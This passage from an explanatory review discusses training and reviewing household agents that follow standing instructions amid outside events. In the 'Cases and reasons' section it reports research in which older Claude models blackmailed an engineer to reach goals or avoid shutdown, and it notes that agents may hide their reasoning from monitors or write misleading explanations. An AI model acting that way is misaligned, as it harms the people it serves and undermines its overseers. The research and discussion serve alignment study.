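*DynaWeave* takes tasks in which only the agent changes anything, then adds outside events to them. For example, another guest might book a hotel room just after the agent finds it free. Some events change what the user wants, some change the environment, and some bring news, such as a typhoon warning. The agent may receive full notice of an event, partial notice or none.

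Each new task keeps the tools and rules of the original, so testers can compare an agent's behaviour with and without the change. The system also revises the scoring and checks that the new scoring agrees with the old when nothing happens. A stricter check requires the new scoring to reject a solution to the original task and accept an adapted one.

The researchers fine-tuned three small Qwen3.5 models on 2,095 successful demonstrations that a larger model produced in 36 environments. They then tested the models on three benchmarks from outside those environments. Gaia2 is the simulated smartphone described earlier. CostBench tests travel planning while prices, preferences and tools change, and ToolMaze tests recovery from tools that fail or return wrong results. The table gives scores before and after training.

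| Model | Gaia2 | CostBench tasks completed | ToolMaze overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.4 → 1.3 | 3.0% → 70.3% | 18.5 → 23.5 |
| 4B | 3.3 → 5.0 | 72.4% → 90.8% | 26.3 → 30.0 |
| 9B | 4.6 → 8.5 | 86.8% → 92.4% | 30.6 → 32.3 |

Every score rose, so some of what the models learned carried over to other tests. It is less clear that they learned to handle change, because the study has no comparison models trained on demonstrations without outside events. On CostBench, the smallest model's share of invalid tool calls fell from 19.8% to 0.2%, so much of its 67-point gain may have come from learning to use tools properly.

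A comparison using 1,048 demonstrations per model gives better evidence that the events mattered. The 4B model completed 87.1% of CostBench tasks after training on all three kinds of event, but 50.4% when the researchers left out changes to the user's request. The training subsets may also have differed in the tasks they covered.

Training helped least with the skills a household agent would need most. On the Gaia2 tasks about adapting to changes, the two smaller models stayed at zero and the largest reached 2.1%, while GPT-5.5 scored 55.0% without this training. The trained models still struggled when a tool returned a wrong result with no error message, or when they had to respond at the right time. In SimuHome, many scheduling failures remained after fine-tuning.

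DynaWeave's scoring would also need changes before it could teach an agent how to read a standing instruction. It removes a requirement only when the user explicitly cancels it, which sensibly stops an agent from moving a meeting because a room is full. But if the original scoring requires an order for milk, that requirement would remain after a housemate buys some, and training would teach the act reading. If the original scoring requires milk in the fridge, the housemate's purchase would satisfy that requirement.

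The system also discards events that don't meaningfully affect the task. An agent trained only on what remains might learn to change its plan whenever anything happens. Shah and colleagues found a similar problem when they gave a language model ten examples of sums that each contained two unknown values. The model learned to ask for the values, but when given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" Adding the original tasks back into training, along with events that don't matter, would probably reduce this risk.

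### Training beside simulated people

The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes environments in which language models play the people an agent serves. These simulated users can be cooperative, vague or emotional. *EAU* (2026) adds an AI system that monitors training and repairs the simulated user, the environment or the scoring when they cause problems. It scored about 15% higher overall than the strongest earlier method on three benchmarks.

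To learn to read standing instructions well, an agent would also need to practise with a housemate who changes things without telling it and is sometimes wrong. Shah and colleagues tested an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always chose a wrong order, the agent kept following it and losing points. Similarly, an agent trained only with sensible housemates might leave the front door unlocked because a housemate forgot to lock it.

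Training may not teach an agent to predict what other people will do. Ni and colleagues fine-tuned a model on records of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret. The model predicted the next board perfectly 65.1% of the time when it had everyone's orders, but only 20.8% of the time when it had just one player's. Larger models and longer histories helped little. In a betting market, where the agent's own large order could drive the price, losing the other orders only reduced the same model's accuracy on the direction of the price from 65.5% to 60.2%. Housemates are probably easier to predict than rivals in a board game, but it still seems wiser to train an agent to check what is in the fridge than to predict whether a housemate has been shopping.

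### Cases and reasons

Developers can't include every household and office in training, so an agent has to apply what it learns to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to train models to do this at Anthropic. The tests placed older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where misconduct, such as blackmailing an engineer, would help the model reach its goal or avoid being shut down. They didn't involve standing instructions.

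Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. After training on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas, it still misbehaved in 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%.

A very different set of examples, conversations in which an AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, did as well with about 1/28 as much text. The model trained on them also did best on a separate automated audit of its behaviour. Training directly on cases like the test had improved the test results but hadn't reduced misbehaviour on such audits. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

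Explaining the reasons for the behaviour in training examples could help agents read standing instructions, because several rules can fit the same examples. Suppose an example shows an agent skipping a milk order after a housemate buys two litres. The agent could learn to skip the order whenever there is milk, whenever a housemate has been shopping, or whenever the household has what it needs for breakfast. An explanation that the housemate bought the milk for everyone's breakfast favours the last rule.

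In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the principles they were meant to follow, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if their earlier documents differed. Documents about why people give standing instructions, and when they expect exceptions, might similarly affect an agent's behaviour, but none of these studies tested this.

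The comparison with Anthropic's dilemmas is limited because the right response there was always to refuse the misconduct, whereas the right response to two litres of milk in the fridge depends on who bought them and why. An agent might learn the purpose of the milk order and still apply it badly, much as agents in the LiveGeo tests described changes correctly and then made the wrong decision.

Anthropic's researchers have also become cautious about how far such training generalises. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This was a broad judgment in a post about research priorities, and it didn't concern standing instructions either. This judgment and the earlier results could both be right if teaching reasons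 works better than teaching cases but still often fails. A developer who trains an agent on instructions about milk and porch lights should therefore test it on quite different tasks, such as handling invoices, before trusting it with those tasks.

### Who decides which answer is right?

The choice of who scores the agent's behaviour during training can determine whose side it takes in a dispute. If only the instruction-giver scores the porch light cases, the agent may learn to turn the light off whenever a housemate turns it on. It may learn to ignore the instruction if only the housemate scores them. Outside reviewers have no stake in the dispute, but they may not know what the people in the house have agreed.

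Using another model as the judge doesn't solve this. Kutasov and colleagues selected training examples with a preference model, which scores responses for use in training. This worked even worse than having a language model remove examples of misconduct. They believe the preference model was poor at recognising good behaviour in those dilemmas.

Some cases have a clear answer because one person has authority over the matter, as when a colleague is in charge of payment terms. For the others, developers could ask some people to judge as the instruction-giver and others to judge as the housemate. If both groups accept, for example, leaving the light on tonight and asking about the rule tomorrow, training could reward that. If they still disagree, developers can leave the case out or choose a policy and tell users what it is, but they shouldn't present one group's preference as the correct answer.

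### Reviewing a decision to stand down

If an agent places no order this Friday, a reviewer can't tell from the order history whether it found the housemate's message or never looked. The reviewer needs to compare what had changed with what the agent read before it decided. *DynaWeave*'s software makes this comparison easier in training because it records outside events separately from changes the agent made.

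An agent's own explanation is useful but may leave out the real reasons for its decision. Lindsey reports growing concern at Anthropic that reading models' outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team is working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Rewarding explanations that sound good could make matters worse, since an agent might learn to write a convincing reason for any decision.

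Reviewers can also test a reason by removing it and running the agent again. Suppose the agent didn't order milk after reading "I've bought this week's milk for everyone". The reviewer can rerun the same Friday several times without the message or any other sign of the purchase. If the agent still doesn't order, the purchase probably wasn't the deciding factor. The reviewer can then change the message to say that the milk is for making yoghurt, and the agent should order. For a real household, a developer could run these tests on a saved copy of what the agent read, while blocking real orders.

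People often don't notice a missed order, so reviewers should randomly check the agent's decisions not to order instead of waiting for complaints. If one in ten of these decisions is wrong, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one mistake (1 − 0.9²⁰). Reviewers should also sample the weeks when the agent did order. If they penalised it only for wrongly skipping orders, they would teach it to order every Friday.
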